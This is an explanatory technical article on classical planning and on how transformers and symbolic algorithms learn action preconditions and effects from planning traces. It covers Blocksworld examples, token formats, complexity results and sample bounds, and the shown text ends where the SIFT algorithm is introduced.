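# Learning the objects, preconditions and effects of classical planning with neural sequence models

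## What a planning problem contains and what a model could learn from it

In classical planning, a branch of artificial intelligence, a planner receives a description of the current state of the world, a goal, and a list of available actions, and it looks for a sequence of those actions that achieves the goal. To keep the problem simple, classical planning assumes that the planner has all the relevant information about the world, that each action has exactly one outcome, and that nothing changes unless an action changes it. Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson introduced the basic formalism, STRIPS, in 1971, and most of the field still uses it or an extension of it.

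Researchers have recently trained neural networks on planning problems written as strings of symbols, much as language models are trained on text. In many of these experiments, the network is not given the rules that govern the actions, only sequences that follow or break them. It may learn the rules in some usable form, or it may learn patterns that match them on familiar inputs but fail elsewhere. To tell which it has learned, we first need to know exactly what the rules consist of.

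### Blocks, atoms and states

Blocksworld, the most common example in the field, has a table, some blocks, and a hand that can hold one block at a time. In one problem with three blocks, C starts on A, while A and B are on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. *On the complexity of blocks-world planning* (Gupta and Nau, 1992) discusses this problem under its usual name, Sussman's anomaly. A planner can achieve half the goal early by putting A on B, but it must then take A off again to get B onto C.

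The objects here are the three blocks. Five predicates describe them: on(x, y), ontable(x), clear(x), holding(x) and handempty. A predicate applied to particular objects is an atom, such as on(C, A), and a state is the set of atoms that are true at one moment. The starting state has six:

on(C, A), ontable(A), ontable(B), clear(B), clear(C), handempty

Every atom missing from the list is false, so there is no need to state that holding(B) is false. The goal is also a set of atoms, on(A, B) and on(B, C), but any state that contains both atoms satisfies it, whichever other atoms are true.

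### Actions and the successor rule

An action schema is a template with variables. It has preconditions, which must be true before the action can happen, and effects, which divide into atoms the action makes true (adds) and atoms it makes false (deletes). A standard domain file headed *4 Op-blocks world* defines four schemas:

| Schema | Preconditions | Adds | Deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| pick-up(x) | clear(x), ontable(x), handempty | holding(x) | clear(x), ontable(x), handempty |
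| put-down(x) | holding(x) | ontable(x), clear(x), handempty | holding(x) |
| stack(x, y) | holding(x), clear(y) | on(x, y), clear(x), handempty | holding(x), clear(y) |
| unstack(x, y) | on(x, y), clear(x), handempty | holding(x), clear(y) | on(x, y), clear(x), handempty |

The hand can pick up a block if the block is on the table, the block is clear (nothing is on top of it), and the hand is empty. Afterwards the hand holds the block, and all three preconditions are false. To stack x on y, the hand must already hold x, and y must be clear. Afterwards x is on y, x is clear, the hand is empty, and y is no longer clear. By convention, a block in the hand does not count as clear, even though nothing is on top of it. A learner cannot infer this from the English word "clear" and has to get it from the data or the written rules.

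An action a is applicable in a state s when s contains all of its preconditions. The next state s′ then follows from a single rule:

s′ = (s ∖ del(a)) ∪ add(a)

Applying an action removes its delete effects from the state, then adds its add effects, and leaves every other atom unchanged. Because most atoms stay the same, consecutive states differ very little. *On Sample-Efficient Generalized Planning via Learned Transition Models* (Gupta, Pallagani and colleagues, 2026) uses this property by training networks to predict the change rather than the whole next state.

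In the starting state above, only pick-up(B) and unstack(C, A) are applicable. Pick-up can't be applied to A because C is on top of it, or to C because C is not on the table. Applying unstack(C, A) removes on(C, A), clear(C) and handempty and adds holding(C) and clear(A). A plan is a sequence of actions in which each action is applicable in the state reached so far and the last state contains the goal. The shortest plan for this puzzle has six actions: unstack(C, A), put-down(C), pick-up(B), stack(B, C), pick-up(A), stack(A, B).

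Papers differ on whether deletes or adds come first. *Symmetry-Aware Transformer Training for Automated Planning* (Fritzsche, Gestrin and Seipp, 2026) applies deletes first, as in the rule above, whereas *From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models* (Núñez-Molina, Gómez and Geffner, 2025) applies adds first. The two orders give the same result unless an action adds and deletes the same atom, which no sensible Blocksworld action does. It can happen in Gripper, where a robot moves between rooms. The version that Fritzsche and colleagues use does not require the two arguments of move to be different rooms, so move(A, A) both deletes and adds the atom that places the robot in room A. If deletes come first, the robot stays in room A. If adds come first, the robot is no longer in any room, and no further action is possible because every Gripper action requires the robot to be in one. Deletes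 come first in what follows.

Researchers usually write all of this in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. A PDDL problem comes in two files (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2026, *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*). One defines the domain, which for Blocksworld means the five predicates and four schemas. The other defines an instance by giving its objects, initial state and goal. The same Blocksworld domain file can be used with any number of blocks.

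### What grounding produces

Replacing the variables of a schema with particular objects is called grounding. With n blocks, there are n ways to ground pick-up(x) and n ways to ground put-down(x). Stack and unstack each take an ordered pair of different blocks, which gives n(n−1) ground actions each and 2n² in total. Pairs that repeat a block can be ignored because those actions can never be applied. For example, stack(A, A) would need A to be in the hand and clear at once. There are n(n−1) atoms for on, n each for ontable, clear and holding, and one for handempty, for a total of n(n−1) + 3n + 1 = (n+1)².

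Three blocks therefore give 18 actions and 16 atoms, and eight blocks give 128 actions and 81 atoms. Corrêa and colleagues test language models on instances with up to 477 blocks. An instance of that size grounds to 455,058 actions and 228,484 atoms, but the lifted description, the one with variables, still has four schemas and five predicates.

A learner has far less to work out in the lifted version. Suppose it must decide, for each action and each atom, whether the atom is a precondition, an add effect, a delete effect or irrelevant. With eight blocks, the ground version has 128 × 81 = 10,368 such pairs. In the lifted version, a schema can refer only to its own variables, so there are just 26 pairs, nine each for stack and unstack and four each for pick-up and put-down. A learner that works with ground actions also has no way to connect stack(A, B) with stack(C, D), so it must learn the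 same rule 56 times. What it learns about eight blocks does not apply to a ninth, although it can still cover a huge number of initial states and goals over the original eight.

Most combinations of atoms describe impossible states. Eighty-one atoms allow 2⁸¹ subsets, about 2.4 × 10²⁴, but eight blocks can form only 394,353 arrangements of towers with the hand empty, plus 301,064 with one block in the hand. No rule in the domain file forbids on(A, B) and on(B, A) from holding together, but the actions never lead to such a state from a sensible starting state. A network trained on sensible sequences is trained on only this small fraction of the subsets, in which many atoms become true or false together.

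### Three other test domains

Most experiments in the literature use Blocksworld, Gripper, Logistics or Visitall. In Gripper, a robot with two grippers carries balls from one room to another. In Logistics, trucks move packages within cities and airplanes move them between airports. According to *The 3rd International Planning Competition* (2011), Gripper and Logistics both date from the first competition, where Gripper exposed the limits of an earlier planner called Graphplan. In Visitall, a robot moves over a grid and must visit its cells.

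Planning domains grow in different ways. Gripper with two rooms and b balls has 8b + 4 ground actions, so the number of actions grows linearly with the number of balls, whereas in Blocksworld it grows quadratically with the number of blocks. In Visitall, each action is a single step, but the goal gets longer with every cell added to the grid. Logistics has several kinds of object, and a package may need a truck, an airplane and a second truck, in that order.

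Papers can use different instances of the same domain, so their scores on Gripper, for example, are not automatically comparable. In Fritzsche and colleagues' version of Gripper, the robot must move all balls from room A to room B. *On Using Admissible Bounds for Learning Forward Search Heuristics* (2023) randomizes each ball's starting and goal locations. In its version of Visitall, the robot must visit several cells instead of all of them.

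### Judging, knowing the rules, and planning

Someone who says that a network "understands" Blocksworld could mean any of three things, and people often cite experiments that measure one as evidence for another.

The network might predict, yes or no, whether the next action is applicable, meaning that it is allowed given the initial state and the actions so far. Plan verification gives a single yes or no for a whole plan, based on whether every action is applicable and the goal holds at the end. *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (Sarrof, Du and colleagues, 2026) studies verification as a task in its own right.

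The model might instead let someone recover the rules, meaning the table of preconditions and effects above or a ground version of it. The output is a domain description that a person can read and an ordinary planner can use.

Or the network might produce a plan, a sequence of actions that leads from a given initial state to a goal. The usual measure is coverage, the number or share of test instances for which the network finds a valid plan.

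Anyone who has the rules can judge applicability mechanically, but few of the other abilities follow from one another so easily. A network can classify action sequences correctly without offering any way to read off a precondition. Núñez-Molina and colleagues note that one of their own models would be only a yes-or-no classifier of action sequences if they had not added special actions that reveal the truth of individual atoms. Good plans are also weak evidence that a model can judge applicability or state the rules. A program that puts every block on the table and then builds the goal towers from the bottom up solves every solvable Blocksworld instance, but it never has to decide whether an action it would not choose is allowed. A complete and correct table of rules does not contain a plan, so finding one still requires search.

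### Why checking is easy and finding is hard

Checking the six-action plan above requires looking up preconditions and updating the state six times. No Blocksworld action has more than three preconditions or five effects, so the work grows in proportion to plan length. Corrêa and colleagues check plans with a program called VAL, which simulates each plan and rejects it at the first fault.

Finding a plan is much harder in general. Bylander (1994) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* that deciding whether a ground STRIPS instance has a plan is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest problems in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory polynomial in the size of the input, with no limit on time.

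A short proof shows that modest memory is enough to decide whether a plan exists. With p atoms there are at most 2ᵖ states, and a shortest plan never visits a state twice, so it has fewer than 2ᵖ actions. To check whether a plan of length N leads from one state to another, the procedure tries every state as a midpoint and checks each half in the same way, with length N/2. After about p halvings, only a single action is left to check, which can be done directly. The procedure stores only one midpoint per level, so it needs little memory, though it can take an astronomically long time.

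For the other half of the proof, Bylander turns an arbitrary computation with limited memory into a planning problem. Atoms represent the contents of a Turing machine's tape, the position of its head and its internal state, and each step the machine can take becomes an action. A plan exists exactly when the machine accepts its input. Helmert and Röger (2025) warn in their lecture slides, *Computational Complexity of Planning*, that the construction depends on each action deleting atoms before adding them, presumably because a machine may write back the symbol it has just read.

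Planning remains PSPACE-complete even when each action has at most two preconditions and two effects. With one of each, it is NP-hard, and *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS^1_1* (Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues, 2026) still lists its exact complexity as open.

Although checking a plan is easy, planning is probably not in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, because the plan itself may be exponentially long. Gupta and Nau show that with blocks of different sizes and limited room on the table, even the shortest plan is exponentially long in some instances. This can happen because actions can delete atoms. If actions could only add atoms, states would only grow, and a shortest plan could have no more actions than there are atoms.

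All of this concerns a planner that must accept any domain. Ordinary Blocksworld is far easier. Putting every block on the table and then building the goal towers takes at most two moves per block, where a move is a pick-up or unstack followed by a put-down or stack. *Linear time near-optimal planning in the blocks world*, by Slaney and Thiebaux, handles ten thousand blocks in a second with methods of this general kind. Only the shortest plan is hard to find, a problem Gupta and Nau proved NP-hard. Gripper, Logistics and Visitall also have simple strategies that always reach the goal. A network could therefore score highly on these four domains by learning a strategy for each, so a high score is little evidence of how well it would search in an unfamiliar domain.

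### The transformer, briefly

Most attempts to learn any of this from strings of symbols use a transformer, the kind of network behind current large language models. Its input is a sequence of tokens from a finite vocabulary. A token might be a whole action, such as stack(B, C), or part of one, such as the name of a block. The network turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers learned during training, and then updates these lists over several layers.

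The central operation in each layer is attention, which amounts to a weighted look back over the sequence. From the current embedding at each position i, the network computes three vectors: a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. It compares the query at position i with the key at each position j up to i, and turns the comparisons into weights:

wᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ≤ᵢ exp(qᵢ·kₘ / √d)

Here d is the length of the query and key vectors. The weights are positive and sum to one, and the result at position i is the weighted average of the values vⱼ. A layer usually runs several such computations, called heads, in parallel. A small feed-forward network then processes each position separately.

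The example plan shows how attention could help a model check an action's preconditions. The fourth action, stack(B, C), requires holding(B) and clear(C). The third action, pick-up(B), made holding(B) true, and the second, put-down(C), made clear(C) true. One attention head could attend to pick-up(B) and another to put-down(C), which together would provide the information needed to tell whether stack(B, C) is applicable. However, training may not find such a solution.

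The weights in the formula depend on what the tokens are, not on their positions. This is a problem for planning because put-down(C) followed by unstack(C, A) is a different history from the reverse. Designers therefore often add positional encodings, which mark each token's position or its distance from other tokens. Some models learn one vector per position, so training on sequences of 50 tokens never adjusts the vector for position 200. Fritzsche and colleagues give this as one reason why PlanGPT, an earlier transformer trained to write plans, does badly on instances larger than those in its training data.

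The usual training task is next-token prediction. At each position the network assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary, and training raises the probability of the token that came next. To generate text, one uses these probabilities to pick a token, appends it to the sequence and repeats.

The training sequences determine which of the three abilities this rewards. In random walks, each action is chosen at random from the applicable ones. The best prediction from the example's starting state is then one half for pick-up(B) and one half for unstack(C, A), so the network has to learn which actions are applicable. If the sequences are shortest plans with the goal written in front, the best prediction is unstack(C, A) alone, since no shortest plan begins by picking up B. This rewards choosing a useful action, and the network can ignore applicable actions that no shortest plan would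 take. Neither kind of training directly scores the network on preconditions and effects, so anyone who wants these rules has to extract them from the trained network.

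## How a planning problem is written as a sequence of tokens

In a planning problem written for a transformer, a token can be a whole action, a single name, or a fragment of a word. This choice, made before training, determines which facts about a domain the network starts with, which it must learn from examples, and whether the input can mention a new object. Sussman's anomaly, the three-block problem above, is small enough to write out in each of the main formats.

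| Format | How it represents "A on B" | Distinct tokens for n blocks |
|---|---|---|
| One token per ground action | the action stack_A_B | 2n² |
| Separate name and object tokens | stack, A, B | n + 13 |
| One vector per atom | a vector computed from on, A and B | n + 11 for the problem |
| Text in subwords | "stack A B", cut into fragments | about 32,000, whatever n is |

### One token per ground action

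Núñez-Molina and colleagues use the most compact format. The six-action plan becomes six tokens:

unstack_C_A, put-down_C, pick-up_B, stack_B_C, pick-up_A, stack_A_B

The underscores and letters help only human readers. The network receives an arbitrary number for each token, so at the start of training it treats stack_A_B and stack_B_C as unrelated.

When each action is a single token, the network does not have to learn argument order, because stack_A_B and stack_B_A are different tokens. It also does not have to work out where one action ends and the next begins. Each position is one time step, which makes it easier to find the last action that changed an atom.

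If each ground action has its own token, a vocabulary built for eight blocks cannot express actions that involve a ninth. The ninth block adds 34 ground actions, none of which has a token. Adding tokens for them after training would not help much, because their embeddings would be untrained.

Núñez-Molina and colleagues obtain lifted schemas only after training, by extracting a ground model from the network and replacing A and B in stack_A_B with variables. This replacement uses the letters in the token's label, which the network was never given. The resulting schema applies to problems with nine blocks, although the network does not.

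### Separate tokens for names and objects

PlanGPT, which Rossetti, Tummolo and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Learning General Policies for Planning through GPT Models*, splits every atom and action into its name and its objects. Special marker tokens, shown here in capitals, separate the parts:

START on C A ontable A ontable B clear B clear C handempty GOAL on A B on B C ACTIONS unstack C A put-down C pick-up B stack B C pick-up A stack A B END

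The sequence has 37 tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 16: five predicates, four action names, three blocks and four markers. With 477 blocks, the vocabulary would have 490 tokens, while there would be 455,058 ground actions.

With a separate token for each name and object, stack A B and stack B C share the tokens stack and B, so what the network learns about stacking in one case can carry over to the other. But the network must now learn argument order, because stack A B and stack B A contain the same three tokens and only their order shows which block ends up on top. It must also learn that an object belongs to the name before it, and that handempty takes no object. To check that stack B C is allowed, it must match this C with a C elsewhere in the sequence to determine whether C is clear.

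PlanGPT generates its plans in the same pieces, first the action name and then each object, so it can produce a sensible action with the wrong object. In Logistics, Rossetti and colleagues found that invalid plans typically load a package into a vehicle that is in a different place. They also add type atoms to the initial state, such as one stating that City1 is a city, because a token number doesn't show what kind of object it stands for.

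The order of the parts depends on the task. PlanGPT puts the goal before the plan because the choice of actions depends on the goal. Sarrof and colleagues, whose network checks whether finished plans are valid, put the goal after the plan, followed by a marker where the network gives its verdict. Each token can attend only to earlier tokens, so their network cannot use the goal while it processes the actions, but whether each action is applicable does not depend on the goal.

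Designers can also split names further. Sarrof and colleagues do this for Lights Out, a puzzle on a five-by-five grid in which pressing a light switches it and its neighbours. In a version with 512 different actions, they write each action as "press", a row, a column and a number for the current on-off pattern, rather than giving it its own token.

### One vector per atom

Fritzsche and colleagues also give each predicate and object its own embedding, but they combine these into a single vector for each atom before the transformer processes them. For on(A, B), they join three embeddings end to end and apply a learned linear map. Written out, this is

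T = W₀E(on) + W₁E(A) + W₂E(B) + b

where E(·) is an embedding, W₀, W₁ and W₂ are the three parts of the learned matrix, and b is a learned constant vector. A padding embedding fills the empty places for predicates with fewer arguments.

The formula distinguishes on(A, B) from on(B, A) because W₁ always multiplies the first argument and W₂ the second. It also makes related atoms similar in a regular way, since replacing B with C adds W₂(E(C) − E(B)) to the vector for both on(A, B) and on(D, B).

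Goal atoms get separate predicates, so the goal on(A, B) becomes goal_on(A, B). The problem is then a set of eight vectors, six for the initial state and two for the goal. It needs no markers or positional encodings, and the order of the atoms cannot affect the result. The network has to learn how on and goal_on are related, because their embeddings start out no more similar than any other two. PlanGPT's format uses the same token for both and distinguishes them by the goal marker.

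Fritzsche and colleagues reject the simpler design of giving each ground atom its own token, because many atoms would then appear too rarely in training. Their plan-generating model still outputs action names and objects one at a time, because a plan, unlike a state, has an order.

Gupta and colleagues rely even less on object names, representing each state with an embedding whose size does not depend on the number of objects.

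### PDDL or English in subwords

General-purpose language models use a tokenizer that cuts text into common fragments. Pallagani, Muppasani and colleagues (2022), in *Plansformer*, took a model that others had trained on computer code and trained it further on planning problems. They kept its tokenizer, with about 32,000 entries, and added tags for the goal, the initial state, and the actions with their preconditions and effects. In their format, the example begins like this:

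GOAL on A B, on B C INIT on C A, ontable A, ontable B, clear B, clear C, handempty ACTION pick-up PRE clear x, ontable x, handempty EFFECT not ontable x, not clear x, not handempty, holding x

The other three schemas follow. This format can name any object, because the tokenizer can build any name from fragments. The network then has to recombine the fragments, and it may treat unrelated blocks such as b1 and b12 as similar when their names share one. English adds further work, because one phrase can stand for two atoms, as in "A and B are on the table".

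Pre-training teaches the network meanings for words such as "stack" and "clear", which may help or mislead it. To check how much large language models rely on these meanings rather than on the stated rules, researchers test them on obfuscated domains, where random or misleading words replace the usual names.

Writing the schemas into the input does not guarantee that the network uses them. Pallagani and colleagues trained a separate version for each domain, so every Blocksworld example contained the same four schemas. A network could learn everything from the example plans without using this constant text.

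### Actions alone, or actions with states

The six-token plan at the start of this section does not mention the initial state, so Núñez-Molina and colleagues define consistency without it. A trace is consistent if, for each precondition of each action, the last earlier action to affect that atom made it true, or no earlier action affected it. This is equivalent to assuming that every atom starts true. Put-down_A followed by put-down_B is therefore consistent, even though a hand that can hold only one block could not put down two in a row.

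Set-up tokens that behave like actions supply real initial states. The token init-false makes every atom false, and then one init-p token for each atom p in the initial state makes that atom true. In the example, the prefix is init-false followed by six tokens, starting with init-on_C_A. After this prefix, put-down_B can no longer be the first action, because init-false has made holding(B) false.

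A second kind of token is used to describe the final state. Test-p has p as its precondition and no effects, so it is applicable exactly when p is true. After the six-action plan, five of the sixteen test tokens are applicable: those for on(A, B), on(B, C), ontable(C), clear(A) and handempty. With these tokens, a network that can only classify actions as applicable or not can also determine whether any atom is true. Because the tests change nothing, they can appear in any order.

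Núñez-Molina and colleagues train two kinds of network on these sequences. In one, each attention head corresponds to an atom, and they build in the meaning of the set-up and test tokens. The other is close to a standard transformer and has to learn what these tokens do, just as it learns what stack_A_B does. The training sequences contain no states between the first and the last, but the test tokens name every atom, so the second network doesn't have to discover that atoms such as clear(A) exist.

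They also try a shorter prefix, in which a single token stands for a complete initial state from a fixed list. The network then has to learn which facts are true in the state each token stands for, and states that are not on the list have no token.

Other formats include the state after every action. In PlanGPT's format, the example plan takes 15 tokens. Adding the state after each action brings this to 80, and the gap widens with more blocks because every state includes every block. With these extra tokens, the network doesn't have to reconstruct the current state from a long history.

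*Planning with Transformers* (Futuhi and Sturtevant, 2026) keeps such inputs short by giving the network only the current step. In the Pancake Puzzle, where the aim is to sort a stack by flipping its top part, the input holds the current stack and the goal. The network outputs a flip, the resulting stack, a second flip and the stack after that, which becomes the current stack in the next input. The network solved over 99% of test problems in this puzzle and in Blocksworld after training on worked examples of one fixed strategy for each.

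In that set-up, the network has to predict each new state correctly, so it can succeed only if it has learned something about the actions' effects. In one of Fritzsche and colleagues' set-ups, a simulator computes the new state instead and blocks inapplicable actions. A valid plan is then weaker evidence that the network has learned the rules, because the simulator has applied them.

### How many sequences describe one problem

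Object names in a planning problem are arbitrary. Changing A to B, B to C and C to A throughout the example leaves the problem the same and changes only the letters in the plan. Three names can be assigned to three blocks in 3! = 6 ways, and eight names to eight objects in 8! = 40,320 ways.

With a larger set of names V for a set of objects O, the first object can take any of |V| names, the second any of the remaining |V| − 1, and so on. The number of namings is

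|V|! / (|V| − |O|)!

Eight blocks can be named from a list of twenty names in about 5.1 billion ways. If objects have types and each type has its own list of names, as in PlanGPT, the formula gives a count for each type, and the total is the product of these counts.

The order of atoms is arbitrary too. An initial state with |I| atoms and a goal with |G| atoms can be written in |I|! × |G|! orders for each naming of the objects. Sussman's anomaly has 6! × 2! = 1,440 orders and 6 namings, so PlanGPT's format allows 8,640 ways to write it. If eight blocks all start on the table and must form a single tower, the initial state has 17 atoms and the goal has 7. This easy problem can be written in 17! × 7! × 8! ways, or about 7 × 10²².

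The product counts some inputs more than once when objects are interchangeable. In a Gripper problem where every ball starts in room A and must go to room B, swapping two balls' names gives the same set of atoms. The exact count is the product divided by the number of renamings that leave this set unchanged.

A planner should return the same plan when the atoms are reordered, and the same plan with the new names when the objects are renamed. PlanGPT sorts the atoms before processing them, but Fritzsche and colleagues warn that the network may still learn to expect certain atoms at certain positions. They instead represent the atoms as a set of vectors, which removes the factor |I|! × |G|! but not the variation in names. To handle that variation, PlanGPT uses training data with randomly renamed objects, and Fritzsche and colleagues add a training objective that rewards ignoring names.

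### Information in object names

Random renaming also keeps the network from relying on naming patterns in the programs that generate training problems. Rossetti and colleagues found that the usual Logistics generator always puts Truck1 in City1, Truck2 in City2, and so on. A network trained on such problems could learn to infer a truck's location from its name, then fail when another generator names things differently. It can learn this without access to the digit in "Truck1", because the tokens for Truck1 and City1 always occur together.

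PlanGPT renames some objects but keeps the location names in Visitall, such as loc-x1-y2, which give a cell's coordinates. A network can learn what surrounds each named cell and ignore the atoms in the problem description that state which cells are connected.

Fritzsche and colleagues tested whether PlanGPT depends on object names by renaming objects in its own test problems. In Visitall, coverage fell from 93.8% to zero. In Blocksworld, where names carry no information, it barely changed, from 99.55% to 99.36%. In Floortile, where robots paint tiles and are named after the colours they carry, renaming only the robots cut coverage from 44.73% to 0.05%. The Floortile result is harder to interpret because Rossetti and colleagues had reported 94.4% before any renaming, and Fritzsche and colleagues could not explain the difference. They also tried only one random renaming in each case, but the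 fall to zero in Visitall leaves little doubt that the published model depended on the names. A network trained with random location names might have learned to use the connections between locations.

### The limit on the number of objects

PlanGPT can accept an object with an unfamiliar name because a program replaces the name with an unused one of the same type from the vocabulary and records the substitution. But PlanGPT can't accept more objects than its vocabulary has names. In the eight domains that Rossetti and colleagues tested, this limit ruled out seven problems from the International Planning Competition, or 4% of the total. PlanGPT's limit of 2,048 tokens per sequence also excludes some problems with long descriptions.

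The vocabulary also contains the predicates and actions of only one domain. Abdelkader, Fiorino and Pellier (2026), in *A complementary study on PlanGPT*, point out that PlanGPT is therefore arguably eight models, one for each domain.

The simplest remedy is to include plenty of spare names. Each name must occur in training, because otherwise the network doesn't learn a useful embedding for it. Sarrof and colleagues draw names at random from a pool with at least as many names as their largest instance has objects. Every name can then appear somewhere in training, even though each small training problem uses only some of them. Their larger test problems contain more objects than any training problem but don't need new names.

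*Interchangeable Token Embeddings for Extendable Vocabulary and Alpha-Equivalence* (2024) aims to remove the limit with embeddings for interchangeable names that let a model handle a larger vocabulary than it had in training. It also proposes a measure of how consistently a model treats inputs that differ only in their names. Subword text already allows as many names as fit in the input, but the network may not handle a ninth block correctly just because its name can be written.

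## What data reveal about preconditions and effects

The training data limit what a learner can conclude about a domain, whatever format the designer chooses. If two sets of rules would produce the same data, no network can tell from the data which set is right, and its choice between them depends only on its architecture and training. Symbolic algorithms, which work directly with lists of possible preconditions and effects, show where these limits lie and how much data is enough. Several have accompanying proofs, which makes them useful for evaluating networks.

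### When the states are visible

Suppose a learner is given the five Blocksworld predicates and the full state before and after every action, and is learning the rules for stack(x, y). It starts with nine candidate preconditions: on(x, y), on(y, x), ontable(x), ontable(y), clear(x), clear(y), holding(x), holding(y) and handempty. It then crosses out any that were false just before a stack action.

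The plan for Sussman's anomaly contains two such actions:

| Action | True before | Becomes true | Becomes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| stack(B, C) | holding(x), clear(y), ontable(y) | on(x, y), clear(x), handempty | holding(x), clear(y) |
| stack(A, B) | holding(x), clear(y) | on(x, y), clear(x), handempty | holding(x), clear(y) |

The first action eliminates six candidates. C happens to be on the table, so ontable(y) remains even though it is not a real precondition. The second action eliminates ontable(y) because B is on top of C by then. The two remaining atoms are exactly the preconditions in the domain file, and the changes between states match the effects in that file.

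Stern and Juba (2017), in *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models*, write these inferences as bounds. If s and s′ are the states before and after an action a, then over all observed uses of a:

pre(a) ⊆ ⋂ s

⋃ (s′ ∖ s) ⊆ eff(a) ⊆ ⋂ s′

States here also list every false atom in negated form, so a delete effect appears as a negated atom that becomes true.

The first bound is only an upper bound on the preconditions, because successful examples can rule atoms out but cannot confirm that any atom is a precondition. A model in which stack has no preconditions fits every successful example. If the training data contain only towers of two blocks, ontable(y) remains a candidate precondition however many examples there are, because every block that receives another is on the table. The same data give a network no evidence about whether stacking a block on a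 taller tower is allowed.

The second bound doesn't determine whether an action has an effect that was already true. C is on the table both before and after stack(B, C), so stack may have no effect on ontable(y), or it may make it true again. Here stack(A, B) rules out the second possibility, since B is not on the table afterwards.

Data can never rule out some redundant preconditions, but these do no harm. For example, a learner that also considers negated preconditions will keep "handempty is false" as a precondition of stack. The hand is never empty while it holds x, so no example from a sensible starting state can remove this precondition, and it never blocks a valid action. Data can therefore identify how a domain behaves in the states its actions can reach, but not the exact text of its domain file.

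Failed actions provide evidence that a precondition is real. *Action Model Learning with Guarantees* (Aineto and Scala, 2024) keeps track of every set of preconditions that fits the data by storing only the most cautious and the most permissive sets. The cautious set starts with all candidates and shrinks with successes, while the permissive set starts empty and grows with failures. Suppose holding(x) and clear(y) are the remaining candidates, and stack(A, B) fails while the hand holds A and C is on B. Only clear(B) is false, so clear(y) must be a precondition. If the hand were empty and C were still on B, either atom could explain the failure, and the algorithm would have to store two permissive sets.

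Plans made with the cautious model always work, but it may miss valid plans. The permissive model has a plan whenever the true model has one, but its plans may fail. Aineto and Scala prove that both converge to the true model with enough examples.

Valid plans and random walks contain no failed actions. Random walks still offer indirect evidence about preconditions, because an action that never occurs in a certain kind of state is probably inapplicable there. Next-token prediction can use these frequencies, which the symbolic algorithms in this section ignore.

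### How many examples are enough

Stern and Juba's algorithm treats each ground action separately. They prove that this many traces are sufficient:

m ≥ (2 ln d) |A| / ε · (|X| + log₂(2|A| / δ))

Here |A| is the number of ground actions, |X| the number of state variables, and d the largest number of values a variable can take. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learned model then fails on at most a fraction ε of problems drawn from the same source as the training problems. For eight blocks, with ε and δ both at 5%, the formula gives about 331,000 traces.

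*Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models* (Juba, Le and Stern, 2021) removes the dependence on the number of objects. Its algorithm, Safe Action Model (SAM) learning, keeps one list of preconditions and one list of effects for each schema, so every use of stack updates the same two lists, whichever blocks are involved. The algorithm starts with every possible precondition, including negated ones, and no effects. After each example, it deletes the preconditions that did not hold and adds any changes it observed to the effects.

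To do this, SAM must translate facts about objects into facts about arguments, which is straightforward only if an action's arguments are all different objects. Suppose an action a(x, y) is applied to the same object twice, as a(o, o), and makes L(o) true. The real effect could be L(x), L(y) or both. Another example with two different objects can resolve this. If L is false of the second object afterwards, L(y) is not an effect, so L(x) must be. The problem never arises in Blocksworld, because stack(A, A) is never applicable. For other domains, Juba and colleagues provide an extended version that records the alternatives and permits an action only when its outcome is certain. The resulting domain description can grow exponentially with the number of unresolved alternatives.

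A model is safe if, whenever it permits an action, the action is really applicable and leads to the state the model predicts, so every plan made with a safe model works. SAM's models are safe partly because SAM never deletes a real precondition. SAM can miss a real effect, but only if the atom that the effect makes true was already true before every observed use of the action. The atom then remains a precondition in the model, so the model permits the action only when the atom is already true and the missing effect would change nothing.

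The price of safety is that the learned model may reject valid plans. Juba and colleagues bound this risk too. Suppose the training traces come from a planner that solves problems drawn at random from some distribution, and the number of traces is

m ≥ (1/ε) · (2 ln 3 · Σ_(F,A) Π_t arity(A, t)^arity(F, t) + ln(1/δ))

Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, SAM returns a safe model that leaves at most a fraction ε of problems from that distribution unsolvable. The sum runs over all pairs of a predicate F and an action schema A, the product runs over object types t, and arity(·, t) is the number of arguments of type t. Each term counts the ways to fill the predicate's arguments with the action's arguments, so the number of traces grows linearly with the potential size of the model.

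The proof counts the possible models. Each possible precondition or effect can be positive, negated or absent, which gives at most 3ᴸ models, where L is twice the sum in the formula. If a model is inconsistent with more than a fraction ε of traces, the chance that it fits m independent traces is at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is no more than e^(−εm). Multiplying by 3ᴸ bounds the chance that any such model fits all m traces, and the formula gives an m large enough to make this bound at most δ.

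In Blocksworld the sum is 32, with five each for pick-up and put-down and eleven each for stack and unstack. These counts include impossible atoms such as on(x, x), which the nine candidates above leave out. With ε and δ at 5%, 1,467 traces are enough, whether the problems have eight blocks or 477. The model stays safe for any number of blocks, but the guarantee about solvable problems applies only to the training distribution.

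In practice, SAM needs far less data. Juba and colleagues tested it on twelve domains from planning competitions. In eleven of them it learned the real model from a single trace, and in Parking it needed two. In Blocksworld it needed from 13 actions with seven blocks to 42 with fourteen. They stopped each run when the learned model became equivalent to the real one, which a learner without access to the real model could not do. They also chose only domains in which an action's arguments are always different objects.

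### When only the actions are visible

If the data contain no states, the learner has to work out which predicates exist as well as how actions affect them. LOCM, which Cresswell, McCluskey and West (2013) describe in *Acquiring planning domain models using LOCM*, does this from lists of actions and their arguments. It models each type of object as a machine that moves between a few states. A block might go from "on the table" to "held" when it is the argument of pick-up, and from "held" to "on another block" when it is the first argument of stack. A state can also have a parameter, such as the block underneath.

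Some well-known domains do not fit a single state machine per object, so Cresswell and Gregory (2011), in *Generalised Domain Model Acquisition from Action Traces*, allow several. But nobody has established exactly which domains these methods learn correctly. Gösgens, Jansen and Geffner (2025), in *Learning Lifted STRIPS Models from Action Traces Alone*, give a small domain in which an action d needs two facts and makes both false. LOCM finds only one of these facts, because one is enough to explain why d never happens twice in a row.

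Their own algorithm, SIFT, considers every predicate the domain might contain and discards those the traces contradict. It does this in four steps.

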